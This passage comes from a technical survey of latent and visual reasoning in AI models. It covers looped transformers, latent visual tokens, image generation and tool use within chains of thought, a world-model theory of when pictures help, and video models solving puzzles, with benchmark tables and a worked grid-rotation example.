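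$$e=P(x),\qquad s_0\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),\qquad s_i=R(e,s_{i-1}),\qquad p=C(s_r)$$

The state $s_0$ is random noise, and each loop improves on it. The block receives $e$ in every loop. If it received $e$ only at the start, the loop would be unstable because its result would depend only on its starting point. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which minimizes a function through repeated small corrections, each based on both the current estimate and the data. With 32 loops, the eight layers perform as much computation as $2+4\times32+2=132$ layers.

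During training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of 32, so the model had to produce sensible output after few loops or many. To save memory, the training signal passed back through only the last eight loops. Two earlier attempts failed. In the first, the hidden states at all positions became nearly identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, so 32 loops were no better than one. A model therefore won't necessarily use latent reasoning just because its architecture allows it.

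In the successful run, extra loops raised accuracy up to a point that depended on the task. SciQ mostly tests recall of scientific facts, while the two ARC sets contain easier and harder science questions. Guessing gives 25% on each:

| Loops | SciQ | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1 | 34.9 | 24.1 |
| 4 | 84.8 | 57.2 | 23.0 |
| 8 | 91.5 | 66.1 | 32.5 |
| 16 | 93.6 | 68.4 | 34.4 |
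| 32 | 93.5 | 69.9 | 38.2 |

The model also benefited from more loops when the prompt was longer. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops with no examples in the prompt, but kept rising until about 32 loops with 25 to 50 examples.

On GSM8K, accuracy rose from zero with one loop to 34.8% with 32 loops, or 42.1% under a more lenient way of reading the answers. The prompt contained eight worked solutions and the model wrote out its own, so it combined reasoning in words with extra hidden computation for each word.

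The one-loop scores exaggerate the benefit of looping, because the model rarely stopped that early in training. Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that always passes through the block once. After 180 billion words and word pieces of training text, it scored 1.8% on GSM8K, while the looped model scored 9.0% at the same stage. This comparison is fairer in data and parameters but not in computation, since the looped model ran about 16 times as many layers per word. During training, it used about as much computation as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. The experiment shows that a small set of weights can make good use of a lot of computation.

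Loops also take extra time and memory to run. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each one is another full pass through the block, which adds to the delay before every word. A standard implementation also stores separate keys and values for each loop, and with many loops this can make a model impractical on small devices. Geiping and colleagues found ways to reduce both the delay and the memory use without retraining. Their model can stop looping once another loop hardly changes its probabilities for the next word, and it needed on average 3.5 more loops for questions about moral scenarios than for school mathematics. It can also keep only four sets of keys and values, overwriting old ones, without scoring lower on a benchmark of conversations.

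Geiping and colleagues hope that looping will capture kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words, such as spatial thinking and physical intuition. Their model takes only text as input, so these experiments can't show whether looping does this.

### Latent tokens that stand for images

Coconut was designed without a way to specify a correct hidden vector. In visual reasoning, obvious candidates are the vectors the vision encoder produces for a picture that would help answer the question. These vectors, called oracle latents, are available only during training, so afterwards the model has to produce its own from the original image and the question.

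In *Latent Visual Reasoning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) built LVR, one of the first systems of this kind. LVR switches from words to latent tokens when it generates a start marker, and continues until the system inserts an end marker after 4, 8 or 16 steps.

Its training loss combines two goals:

$$\mathcal L=\underbrace{-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t)}_{\text{next-token loss}}+\lambda\,\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert h_k-z_k\rVert^2}_{\text{distance to oracle latents}}$$

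The first term covers the $T$ words of the answer, where $p(y_t)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct word $y_t$, given everything before it. A word with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a word with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3. In the second term, $h_k$ is the model's $k$-th latent token and $z_k$ is the oracle latent it should match. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first.

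Some systems use cosine distance instead of squared distance. Cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors. The vectors (1, 0) and (2, 0) have a squared distance of 1 but a cosine distance of 0.

Deciding when to stop latent reasoning was difficult. Li and colleagues tried training a special vector to signal the end of latent mode, but the model often failed to stop, and its accuracy on V* fell from 81.7% to 39.8%. When they trained the model to predict the end marker itself, it skipped the latent steps altogether. A fixed number of latent steps worked best, even though it gives easy questions as many steps as hard ones.

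### Where the targets come from

These systems differ mainly in how they construct the oracle latents. *Mirage*, Yang and colleagues' system, starts with a helper picture for each training question. For a maze, this is the map with the correct route drawn in red arrows. For a jigsaw, it shows a candidate piece next to the rest of the image. The VLM encodes the picture, and Mirage averages the result down to four vectors.

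In the first stage of training, the model learns to reproduce these vectors, with a latent loss that measures its error by cosine distance. Mirage applies its weight of 0.1 to the word loss rather than the latent loss, which makes matching the vectors relatively more important. In the second stage, Yang and colleagues remove the latent loss, and the model feeds back its own vectors and learns only from the words that follow. Both stages helped on a maze-planning task, where the full method reached 58%, compared with 52% without the first stage and 21% without the second. More latent tokens weren't always better, as accuracy on a related maze task dropped from 87% with four to 75% with eight.

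LVR needs no additional picture. It trains on 438,000 questions from the Visual CoT dataset, each with a box around the part of the image that matters for the answer. The oracle latents are the visual tokens inside that box, without averaging. This makes the targets easy to produce and preserves detail, but they can show only what is already in the image. During training, the length of the latent sequence equals the number of tokens in the box, but in use it is fixed, regardless of the size of the relevant region.

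Both designs have a weakness, according to *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026). Averaging, as in Mirage, can blur the details that distinguish one image from another. Matching a long sequence of visual tokens, as in LVR, can cause the latents to collapse at test time.

In *Monet*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) avoid using the encoder's vectors as direct targets. They first train a model on solutions that mix text with helpful pictures. A copy of this model then learns to write latent tokens. These tokens can draw on the helpful picture but the words after them cannot, so any information from the picture has to reach those words through the latents. For the words that state what the picture shows, training pushes the copy's hidden states towards those of a teacher that sees the picture directly. The copy's latents then become the targets for the final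 model, which has to match them at every layer without ever seeing the helpful picture.

In the middle stage, the matching loss can change the model only through the latent tokens. When Wang and colleagues let it act on other hidden states too, accuracy on V* fell from 82.2% to 46.1%, perhaps because the model could then lower the loss without improving its latents.

Monet also adapts reinforcement learning to vectors. GRPO needs the probability of each step, which a latent token doesn't have. Wang and colleagues supply one by treating the old vector $h^{\text{old}}$ as a random draw from a bell curve centred on the vector $h^{\theta}$ that the updated model would produce. The ratio between new and old probabilities becomes

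$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h^{\text{old}}-h^{\theta}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed width. If the old vector led to a correct answer, training pulls the new one towards it. This is something of a fiction, because the network computes the vector and draws nothing at random. But it worked better than GRPO on all five benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used. On VisualPuzzles, a set of abstract puzzles unlike the training data, the model scored 30.5% before reinforcement learning, 31.5% after GRPO and 35.0% after the new method.

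*Lantern* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth system, LanteRn, which takes the visual tokens inside a marked box, as LVR does, and averages them into a fixed number of vectors, as Mirage does. The model alternates between text and latents within one solution. It writes what it needs to look for, produces the latents, and then writes what follows from them. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers and the use of a latent block, because without the second reward the model might go back to reasoning in text alone.

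All four systems improved on the models they started from. LanteRn uses the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, and the others use the 7-billion-parameter version. The table gives one result for each, along with a control that used the same training questions but no latent tokens (accuracy in %):

| System | Benchmark | Original model | Control | With latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage | Maze planning | 6 | 72 | 76 |
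| LVR | V* | 78.5 | 79.1 | 81.7 |
| Monet | V* | 76.4 | 81.7 | 83.2 |
| LanteRn | Visual CoT | 66 | 82 | 83 |

For three of the four, ordinary training accounts for most of the improvement. V* also has only 191 questions, so LVR beats its control there by five questions and Monet beats its own by three. Monet also had an advantage because Wang and colleagues chose the best of four latent lengths at test time.

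Some other results are stronger. On MMVP, which tests whether a model can detect subtle visual differences, LVR scored 72.0% and its control 65.7%. Monet beat its control by about 4 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite and by more than 6 on HRBench8K, although adding GRPO to the control cut the HRBench8K lead to about 1 point. LanteRn scored 54% on locating objects, compared with 47% for its control.

The maze result also depends on the choice of control. The 72% in the table comes from a model that learned to answer immediately. When the model also had to write out its reasoning, it scored 47% without latents and 58% with them. The latents raised the score in both cases, but by less than the written reasoning lowered it. Yang and colleagues suggest that tasks relying heavily on perception may not benefit from written reasoning, and that the training solutions, which another model wrote, contained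 mistakes.

Researchers disagree about why latents raise accuracy. *Mental Imagery That Matters* (2026) reports that disturbing the visual latents of several such systems, including Mirage, affects the answer much less than disturbing the text around them.

### Mixing words and pictures in one set of vectors

The four systems use hidden vectors for visual content and text for everything else. Three later designs drop this division. In Mull-Tokens, Ray, Abdelkader and colleagues start with solutions that contain both sentences and pictures. Before each step, they insert a special token and train its hidden state to predict the next word if the step is text, or the encoder's vector if it is a picture. They then remove the written and drawn steps, keep a fixed set of about 20 special tokens, and train only on the final answer.

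The model processes all 20 Mull-Tokens together instead of feeding each token's output back as the next input, so they are not latent tokens in the strict sense. This makes them fast, but the model can't use them to do more dependent steps than fit in one pass through its layers. When Ray and colleagues fed the vectors back, accuracy was lower at every length they tested. Either their benchmarks don't require long chains of dependent steps, or errors in the fed-back vectors cancelled the benefit.

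The original Qwen2.5-VL model averaged 44.3% on four spatial reasoning benchmarks. Training on answers alone raised the average to 50.9%, and Mull-Tokens raised it to 53.9%. Training on written reasoning gave only 48.9%, and a Mirage-style mix of text and visual latents gave 50.5%. Ray and colleagues found that the Mirage-style model rarely switched to its visual latents, and that forcing it to do so lowered its score on BLINK, one of the four benchmarks, by 2 points.

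Ray and colleagues varied the first stage of training to test whether the tokens hold anything useful or only add computation. On BLINK, models scored 59.2% without that stage, 65.9% when it used only text and 66.8% when it used text and pictures, so most of the gain came from text. Adding pictures helped more on the reasoning-heavy parts of BLINK (3.5 points) and on questions about movement and action in real scenes (over 6 points).

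During training, *UniVLR* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) renders the written reasoning steps and the helpful pictures together as a single image. A vision encoder processes this image, and averaging over a coarse grid reduces its output to 24 vectors, which serve as the oracle latents. At test time, the model produces 12 latents, half as many as in training, and then the answer, with no written reasoning in between. Jiang and colleagues chose 12 after testing several numbers.

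UniVLR raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on V* from 77.4% to 82.7%, and its scores on three other benchmarks by about 3 to 5 points. Jiang and colleagues report that rival systems generate 190 to 270 tokens per question. Their claim that UniVLR is more accurate is less certain. UniVLR beats Monet in their tests, where Monet scored 79.1% on V*, but Wang and colleagues reported 83.2% for Monet on V*. Wang and colleagues' scores for Monet on the four benchmarks average 69.4%, compared with 68.9% for UniVLR. Such differences between test set-ups are as large as many of the gains in this field.

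*Uni-LaDiR* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to 3D scans and data on a robot's state. One encoder converts each training step, whatever its form, into a block of vectors of the same size. These vectors have to help predict the later steps and the final answer or action, but they don't have to reproduce the original step, so the encoder can drop whatever the rest of the solution doesn't need.

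The model generates each block by *diffusion*, a method better known from image generators. Training mixes the correct block $z$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $(1-t)\epsilon+tz$, where $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the correct block). The model receives this mixture, the question and the earlier blocks, and learns to predict $z-\epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the correct block. If a block were a single number, with $\epsilon=0.2$ and $z=1$, the halfway mixture would be 0.6 and the direction would be 0.8. To produce a new block, the model starts from noise and follows its predicted directions in small steps.

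Diffusion suits problems with several good next steps. If one training solution goes left around an obstacle and another goes right, a model that minimises squared distance will produce a vector between the two that represents neither. A diffusion model can produce a vector for one or the other. Diffusion also makes the latent vectors random, so the same question can lead to different chains of reasoning, as it can when a model reasons in words.

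Kang and colleagues report most gains in relative terms. On four benchmarks of mathematics and logic, Uni-LaDiR's accuracy was 7.3% higher than the best competing latent method's. If the competing method scored 40%, the gain would be 2.9 points. The robot experiments are a cleaner comparison, because the strongest competing method, LaST₀, used the same underlying model and demonstrations but kept a separate set of vectors for each kind of data. Over ten manipulation tasks, LaST₀ succeeded in 82% of attempts and Uni-LaDiR in 87%.

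### The L-shape as a vector

To solve the grid puzzle in latent tokens, a model would need vectors that represent the rotated shape before it writes any coordinates. Suppose each cell is 28 pixels wide, so that one visual token in Qwen2.5-VL covers exactly one cell. Let $F$ be the vector for a filled cell and $E$ the vector for an empty one. Encoding a picture of the rotated grid then gives nine oracle latents:

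```
F F F
F E E
E E E
```

If a model produced these nine vectors, it could read off the coordinates of the filled cells or rotate the shape again.

Mirage would average them into fewer vectors. With one vector per row, the targets become $F$, $(F+2E)/3$ and $E$. The middle one shows that the second row has one filled cell, but not which cell it is. A mirror-image L, with its foot at (2,3), would produce the same three vectors, and the main purpose of a rotation test is often to check whether a solver can tell a shape from its mirror image. Real encoders also mix position and surroundings into each vector, so some of this information could survive, but averaging doesn't guarantee that.

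LVR would have a different problem, because its targets come from the original image, which doesn't contain the rotated shape. The latents could pick out the L in its first orientation, but the model would have to do the rotation elsewhere. Monet's targets could include the rotation if the training solutions contained a picture of the rotated grid and a sentence such as "the top row is now full". However, about 95% of its training examples come from a collection that only crops images or draws boxes on them, so it would have had little practice with this kind of change.

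UniVLR's canvas could show the rotated grid beside the written rule and its four results, all compressed into the same few vectors. In Mull-Tokens and Uni-LaDiR, the vectors would only need to encode nine yes-or-no facts, in any form the model could turn into the right coordinates, and wouldn't have to resemble a grid.

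## The case for reasoning in pictures and video

A list of filled cells and a drawing of the grid contain the same facts, but some questions are much easier to answer from the drawing. Larkin and Simon explained why in *Why a Diagram Is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987), a classic cognitive science paper. They call two representations *informationally equivalent* if anything that follows from one also follows from the other, and *computationally equivalent* only if the inferences are also about equally quick and easy. A list and a diagram can be informationally equivalent without being computationally equivalent, because a diagram organizes facts by location. A solver that finds one fact it needs will often find the others next to it.

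Suppose a solver has to find which filled cells in a grid touch. Given a list of 1,000 filled cells, a simple method compares every pair, which takes 499,500 comparisons. On the grid itself, the solver can check the four neighbours of each filled cell, which takes 4,000 checks.

It is unclear how much of this applies to transformers. Attention can find "(2,1)" anywhere in the text in one operation, so a model searches lists better than a person. But a vision encoder processes the whole picture at once, and its vectors may already represent which shapes touch. A picture step helps only if the model can get the right picture and read it correctly.

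### Pictures made with tools

An ordinary VLM can't draw, so early visual CoT systems gave it tools. In Visual Sketchpad, which Hu, Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model writes short programs that call other software to crop a picture, mark objects or estimate depth. Worked examples in the prompt show the model when to use each tool. In 2025, OpenAI brought the idea to its commercial models. *Thinking with images* describes how o3 and o4-mini crop, enlarge and rotate a user's picture during their chain of thought.

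Cropping helps because an enlarged crop spreads small details over more visual tokens. If the system shrank the photograph to fit the model's input limit, cropping from the original also recovers lost pixels.

DeepEyes (2025), one of the systems that Cai and colleagues compared with their written zoom, learned to crop through reinforcement learning, without worked examples. At any point, the model can write the corner coordinates of a box. The system cuts out that region and adds its visual tokens to the context, and the model carries on. GRPO then compares several solutions to the same question, using the reward

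$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{format}} + \mathbf 1[\text{correct}]\,R_{\text{tool}}$$

The first term of the reward is for a correct answer, the second is for the required format, and the third is a bonus for cropping, which the model gets only if its answer is right. If wrong answers also earned the bonus, the model could collect it with pointless crops. Without any bonus, it might rarely try cropping. Training changes the probabilities of the words and coordinates the model wrote, but excludes the crop's visual tokens because the model didn't generate them.

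Later systems widened the range of tools. PyVision (2025), for example, lets a model write its own image-processing programs. But a program can only do what someone has worked out how to code. *Reasoning with Image Generation* (Singhi, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of steps that would each need a purpose-built tool, such as removing an arbitrary object that blocks the view or showing a scene from another side.

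### Pictures the model generates

An image generator can draw things that the input doesn't show. *Imagine while Reasoning in Space* (2025) introduced Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought, in which a unified model writes a step in words, draws the resulting situation and continues from there. *Visual Planning: Let's Think Only with Images* (2025) leaves out the words. Its model starts from a picture, such as a maze with a marker in it, and redraws the maze after each move until the marker reaches the goal.

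In *Visual Planning*, the model first learns to imitate random walks, so it can draw every kind of legal move without preferring a particular route. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then teaches it which moves to make. The model draws several candidates for the next picture, and a program compares each one with the current picture to identify the move. Moves towards the goal earn a reward, legal moves that make no progress earn nothing, and impossible moves, such as going through a wall, earn a penalty. GRPO works here because the model builds each picture from a fixed vocabulary of image tokens and computes a probability for each token, as it would for words.

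### The world-model argument

In *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most developed theory of when generated pictures should help. They argue that reasoning about physical things involves keeping track of a changing world, and that pictures are sometimes the better way to do it.

They treat each task as a *multi-observable Markov decision process*, which has a hidden state $s$, actions $a$, and a rule $p(s'\mid s,a)$ for how an action changes the state. The solver gets only *views* of the state, $o=e_\phi(s)$, where $\phi$ sets the kind of view. In the grid puzzle, the state is the set of cells the L fills, and the action is a quarter turn. One choice of $\phi$ gives a drawing of the grid, and another gives a list of coordinates.

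A *world model* in this sense has two abilities. *World reconstruction* means predicting a new view of a state from other views of it, such as the back of a stack of cubes from its front and top. *World simulation* means predicting what comes next after an action, such as unfolding a sheet of paper:

$$\text{reconstruction: } p_\theta(o_{\phi_{n+1}}\mid o_{\phi_1},\dots,o_{\phi_n}) \qquad \text{simulation: } p_\theta(o_{t+1}\mid o_{\le t},a_{\le t})$$

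A solution is then a series of pairs $(r_1,o_1),(r_2,o_2),\dots$, where $r_i$ is a line of written reasoning and $o_i$ is the resulting view. Wu and colleagues compare three ways of handling $o_i$. In *implicit* world modelling, the model leaves out $o_i$ and has to track the state in its hidden states. In *verbal* world modelling, it writes the state as coordinates or a table of symbols. In *visual* world modelling, it draws the state as a picture.

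Their first theorem shows that the error in the model's answers is at most the sum of its reasoning errors and its errors in producing the views. An explicit view may make the next line of reasoning easier, but it's also one more thing to get wrong. The second theorem limits how much the views can help:

$$I(V;\,r\mid C)\;\le\;\min\{\,I(V;\,S),\;I(r;\,H)\,\}$$

Here $V$ is the set of views produced so far, $S$ is the states they show and $r$ is the next line of reasoning. $C$ consists of the input image, the question and the earlier reasoning, which are what the model has without those views. $H$ consists of the question, the earlier reasoning and all the states so far. $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. So views help only to the extent that they reveal the state and the next step depends on that state. A photorealistic drawing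 of the grid would add shadows and textures that no later step uses.

According to one corollary, pictures add no information when the input shows the whole state and every action has exactly one possible outcome. Wu and colleagues use this to explain why pictures didn't help their model with mazes. But pictures did help with another of their tasks, which involves a ball bouncing off walls, even though the ball is also fully visible and follows fixed rules. This is probably because mutual information doesn't measure the effort of computing something. The first image determines every later bounce, but a model still has to work them out. The corollary assumes enough data and a capable enough model. Without those, Larkin and Simon's distinction applies, and a picture can save work without adding information.

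Wu and colleagues' second argument is about what models already know. The internet has many videos of people folding paper but few detailed descriptions of where each corner goes. A model that has learned from both should therefore need less extra training to predict the next picture of a fold than to predict the next description. They support this with a bound on the excess error after fine-tuning:

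$$\text{excess error}\;\le\;2\varepsilon_{\text{gen}}+L_Q\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{4}{\mu}\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}-r\right)_{+}$$

$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ is the distance between the original training data $P$ and the task data $Q$, and $r$ is how far fine-tuning may move the model's weights. The constants $L_Q$ and $\mu$ describe how sharply errors change as the weights move. The plus sign means that a negative value in the brackets counts as zero, and $\varepsilon_{\text{gen}}$ covers the error from having few examples. The second term favours whichever medium is closer to what the model already knows. The first term may favour words, because pictures are more complex and harder to learn from scratch. The bound doesn't show which effect is larger, so testing the hypothesis requires experiments.

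### Where generated pictures helped

Wu and colleagues ran their experiments on BAGEL, an openly released unified model. They prepared different versions of the worked solutions for each task. For paper folding, the visual version shows a picture of the sheet after each unfolding. The verbal version gives two tables, one for the squares the paper covers and one for the holes. The implicit version omits both tables.

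Training on the visual version used the usual next-token loss for words and, for pictures, a diffusion loss like the one Uni-LaDiR uses for its latent blocks. Reinforcement learning followed for three of the tasks. BAGEL's pictures have no token probabilities for GRPO to adjust, so this stage rewarded only the words and included a penalty to keep picture generation close to what it had been.

The table gives BAGEL's accuracy with pictures, which Wu and colleagues list on their project page, and the best score from five commercial and two openly released VLMs, all without training on these tasks (accuracy in %):

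| Task | BAGEL with pictures | Best untrained VLM | Did pictures beat text on BAGEL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper folding | 39.2 | 27.0 | yes |
| Moving and changing objects | 66.6 | 75.4 | yes |
| Ball tracking | 57.6 | 55.3 | yes |
| Views of a cube stack | 76.8 | 53.3 | yes |
| Positions in real rooms | 38.4 | 49.6 | yes, on two of six question types |
| Maze | 70.6 | 83.9 | no |
| Sokoban | 39.3 | 99.3 | no |

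The commercial models date from early 2026 or earlier, and BAGEL had an advantage because it was trained on each task. The last column is a fairer test because it compares versions of the same model.

On paper folding, pictures matched the accuracy of written tables with less than a quarter of the training examples, as the argument from prior knowledge predicts. With cube stacks, pictures kept a lead of about 10% even on stacks larger than any in training. Wu and colleagues also checked the intermediate views, ignoring colour. More than half of the drawn views had the right shape, while the written ones were almost always wrong. The true gap may be smaller, because a program checked the written views for matching symbols while Gemini 3 Pro judged the drawings, perhaps more leniently.

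The model uses a few photographs of a real room to answer questions about where things are. It can draw what the camera would see after turning, say, 45 degrees to the right. Accuracy rose from 46.5% to 60.9% on questions about an object's position relative to the camera, and from 37.3% to 54.4% on those about a region's. It fell slightly on the other four types of question, so overall accuracy rose only from 34.8% to 38.4%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to weak spatial understanding in the written parts and poor image quality.

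These results give stronger evidence that drawing the state is better than leaving it implicit than that drawing is better than writing it down. Only two of the five wins, paper folding and cube stacks, are against an explicit written state. For moving objects and ball tracking, Wu and colleagues left out the verbal version because models struggle to read exact coordinates from such images. The results for real rooms also compare pictures only with implicit tracking.

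Wu and colleagues ruled out two other explanations for text's lower scores. The first was that BAGEL was bad at reasoning in words because its developers focused on images. Qwen2.5-VL, which builds on the same language model, did about as well as BAGEL after training on the same text solutions. The second was that text needed reinforcement learning to catch up. Reinforcement learning raised scores for both media on the three tasks where they tried it, but the gap remained.

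Mazes and Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, require a model to remember only one or two positions on a grid. In the maze, BAGEL did slightly better when it didn't write or draw those positions. To find out how, Wu and colleagues replaced every coordinate in the written solutions with a blank marker, then trained a small network to guess the missing coordinates from BAGEL's hidden states at those markers. After BAGEL had trained on solutions with the blanks, the guesses were almost always right, so the model was tracking its position without having the coordinates written down.

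### Asking another model to draw

BAGEL needed training for each task. Singhi and colleagues tried to get similar benefits without training, by letting a strong VLM request pictures from a separate image generator. In their system, REIMAGIN, the VLM writes a thought and then a short program that can crop or overlay images, do calculations, or send the generator a request in plain language. The result goes into the context, which the VLM uses to choose its next step. In one example, the question is what a toy aeroplane will hit if it moves forward. The VLM has the generator draw an arrow from the aeroplane's nose. The arrow ends at a brown minivan, which the VLM gives as its answer.

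Singhi and colleagues tested the system on six tasks. In *path tracing*, which they created, the model follows dashed lines from numbers to letters, and the generator makes the lines solid. For the counting task, it removes a black square that hides some of the objects. These are the results with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the VLM and Nano Banana Pro as the generator (in %). In the "Generator off" column, the drawing tool returned the input unchanged, while the prompts and all other tools stayed the same:

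| Task | No tools | Visual Sketchpad | Generator off | REIMAGIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path tracing | 71.5 | 74.7 | 77.5 | 89.0 |
| Collisions | 60.3 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 69.7 |
| Positions in rooms | 52.0 | 57.0 | 54.5 | 59.0 |
| Missing puzzle piece | 37.2 | 38.5 | 36.5 | 42.3 |
| Relative depth | 91.7 | 99.2 | 92.7 | 94.6 |
| Counting hidden objects (error, lower is better) | 8.9 | 9.7 | 7.7 | 7.1 |

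The generator helped on every task, most clearly in path tracing. The weaker Qwen3.5-27B gained even more there, rising from 35.7% with no tools to 78.5%. Visual Sketchpad did better at judging depth, where it has a specialised tool. The puzzle result is weak evidence because the test has only 26 questions and the gain over no tools is little more than one question.

The gain on rooms depended on choosing among several generated pictures. The system first combines two photographs of a room and then draws a floor plan, which can vary a lot between attempts. It scored 59.0% when it generated ten candidates and Gemini picked the best. With one candidate, it scored 51.0%, lower than with the generator off.

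The VLM also needed a strategy for what to request from the generator. The scores in the table come from prompts that included a human-written strategy for each task. With the same generator but no strategy, Gemini scored 72.8% on path tracing and 49.3% on rooms, about the same as or worse than with no tools. An automatic search over prompts recovered most of the loss, raising the scores to 87.3% and 56.7%. For path tracing, the search also found that solid lines help, but the prompt it produced specified colours too, which the generator often got wrong.

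Singhi and colleagues inspected 120 of the generated pictures, and 75% of them showed what the VLM had asked for. The final answer was correct 87% of the time when the picture matched the request and 43% of the time when it didn't. Some of this difference may be because hard questions make both drawing and answering harder. The whole process cost about $0.16 per question and took 76 seconds, compared with $0.01 and 38 seconds for Gemini alone.

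### Chains of frames

A video generator produces many pictures in a row, so it can show how a situation changes as well as how it ends. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, call this a *chain of frames*, by analogy with a chain of thought. They tested Google's Veo 3 on tasks it had not been specifically trained for. Given a starting image and an instruction, the model generated an eight-second clip at 24 frames per second. For a maze, the instruction was to slide a red circle along the white path to the green circle, and a program checked whether the red circle crossed a wall.

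On mazes of 5 by 5 cells, Veo 3 produced at least one correct clip in ten attempts for 78% of the mazes. Veo 2, about half a year older, did so for 14%. This measure is generous, since a model with a one-in-seven chance of solving each maze per attempt would get about the same score as Veo 3. Wiedemer and colleagues see an advantage for working step by step in a visual medium, but the comparison with other models is less clear. Nano Banana, an image generator that draws the solution in a single picture, did as well or better on rectangular mazes but failed on irregular ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Veo 3 on small mazes given as text, though not on those of 9 by 9 cells, and it did poorly when the maze was an image.

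*Thinking with Video* (2025) tested OpenAI's Sora 2 on a benchmark that mixes visual puzzles with ordinary text problems. Sora 2 did better than the VLMs in the comparison on tasks that require drawing a geometric construction, such as extending two lines until they meet. It also got 92% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by writing out solutions in the video and speaking the answers. But a language model rewrites the user's prompt before video generation begins, and *Thinking with Video* concludes that this language model probably solves most of the text problems. Wiedemer and colleagues suspect that a prompt rewriter also solved the Sudoku puzzles they gave Veo 3. For mazes and symmetry, they checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro, working without the video model, couldn't reliably find the answer from the image.

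Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, concluded that such models were not yet reliable on their own. Newer work shows how much training can add. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VBVR-Pro*, wrote programs that generate 300 kinds of visual puzzle, each with a solution as a video, as one or more still images, and as images mixed with text. They could therefore train different kinds of generator on the same problems. Fixed programs score the results from 0 to 1 by checking details such as colours, positions and paths. These are the best trained models of each kind:

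| Output | Model | All tasks | Kinds seen in training | New kinds | New kinds: moving and rotating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Wan2.2 | 0.670 | 0.808 | 0.532 | 0.763 |
| Images mixed with text | SenseNova-U1 | 0.638 | 0.811 | 0.464 | 0.451 |
| Images only | FLUX.2 | 0.407 | 0.484 | 0.330 | 0.141 |

On familiar kinds of puzzle, a few well-chosen pictures worked as well as a video. Video did best on new puzzles, especially when things had to move or rotate. The picture and video models differ in size and earlier training, so the medium may not explain the whole gap. But commercial generators that had no training on these puzzles show a similar pattern. The image generator Nano Banana Pro scored higher overall than the video generator Seedance 2.0, 0.564 to 0.499, but on new puzzles about moving and rotating, Seedance led 0.588 to 0.243.

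Xu and colleagues also retrained SenseNova-U1 in two ways to compare how much pictures and words contributed. Its overall score dropped from 0.638 to 0.527 when a single picture replaced the series, but only to 0.629 when meaningless filler replaced the written reasoning.

### Motion, contact and cost

Video frames suit motion because very little changes from one to the next. At 24 frames per second, a ball crossing the screen at 240 pixels per second moves 10 pixels per frame, and when it reaches a wall, the next frames only have to show it moving the other way. A written solution would need the ball's exact position and direction, the equation of the wall and a correct calculation for each bounce. Contact between objects is also easy to miss with only a start and an end picture. A generator could draw a box on the far side of a fence without showing how it got there. Ordinary videos contain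 many examples of things moving, colliding and coming to rest, so a video model learns about such events before anyone gives it a puzzle.

A video that changes in small steps can still contain wrong ones. Veo 3 often keeps animating a scene after it has solved the task, so Wiedemer and colleagues scored both the best frame and the last one. A video model also need not compute frames in the order they appear. A typical video diffusion model starts from noise for the whole clip and refines all the frames together in rounds. Each round depends on the previous one, and the end of the clip can influence its beginning.

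Video also takes a lot of computation. An eight-second clip at 24 frames per second has 192 frames. If Qwen2.5-VL processed them as separate images of 1,280 by 720 pixels, each would take about 1,200 visual tokens and the clip about 230,000. Video generators compress their frames, which reduces the work, but they still need far more computation than a short written solution. Xu and colleagues consider images mixed with text a good compromise, because they take much less computation to generate than video. Wiedemer and colleagues expect video to get cheaper, citing an estimate that the price of a given level of language-model performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 per year.

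A model may also keep some of the benefit without drawing anything at test time. In *Beyond Visual CoT*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues trained a model to predict the encoder's vectors for future video frames alongside the text of the answer. After training, the model answers directly. It matched or beat visual CoT at anticipating what happens next in a video, with less than a fifth of the delay, and it beat text-only training in all six tests. The benefit on such tasks may come more from learning to predict pictures than from producing them.

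### The L-shape as frames

For the grid puzzle, a tool that rotates images would do all the work in one step, and the model would only have to read off the result. A video model has to produce the rotation itself. The table shows where the centres of the four filled cells should be in four of the frames. The first number is the distance to the right of the grid's centre and the second the distance above it, both in cell widths:

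| Turn | Starts at (1,1) | Starts at (2,1) | Starts at (3,1) | Starts at (3,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| 30° | (−0.37, 1.37) | (−0.87, 0.50) | (−1.37, −0.37) | (−0.50, −0.87) |
| 60° | (0.37, 1.37) | (−0.50, 0.87) | (−1.37, 0.37) | (−0.87, −0.50) |
| 90° | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) |

In the last frame, the cells fill the top row and the left cell of the middle row, which is the correct answer. The model has to keep the L rigid while turning it a little in each frame, but it doesn't calculate these numbers. If the turn takes two seconds, each of the 48 frames adds less than 2 degrees, and no cell's centre moves by more than a twentieth of a cell width. Turning the L into its mirror image would require a visible break in the motion, such as the foot jumping to the other side.

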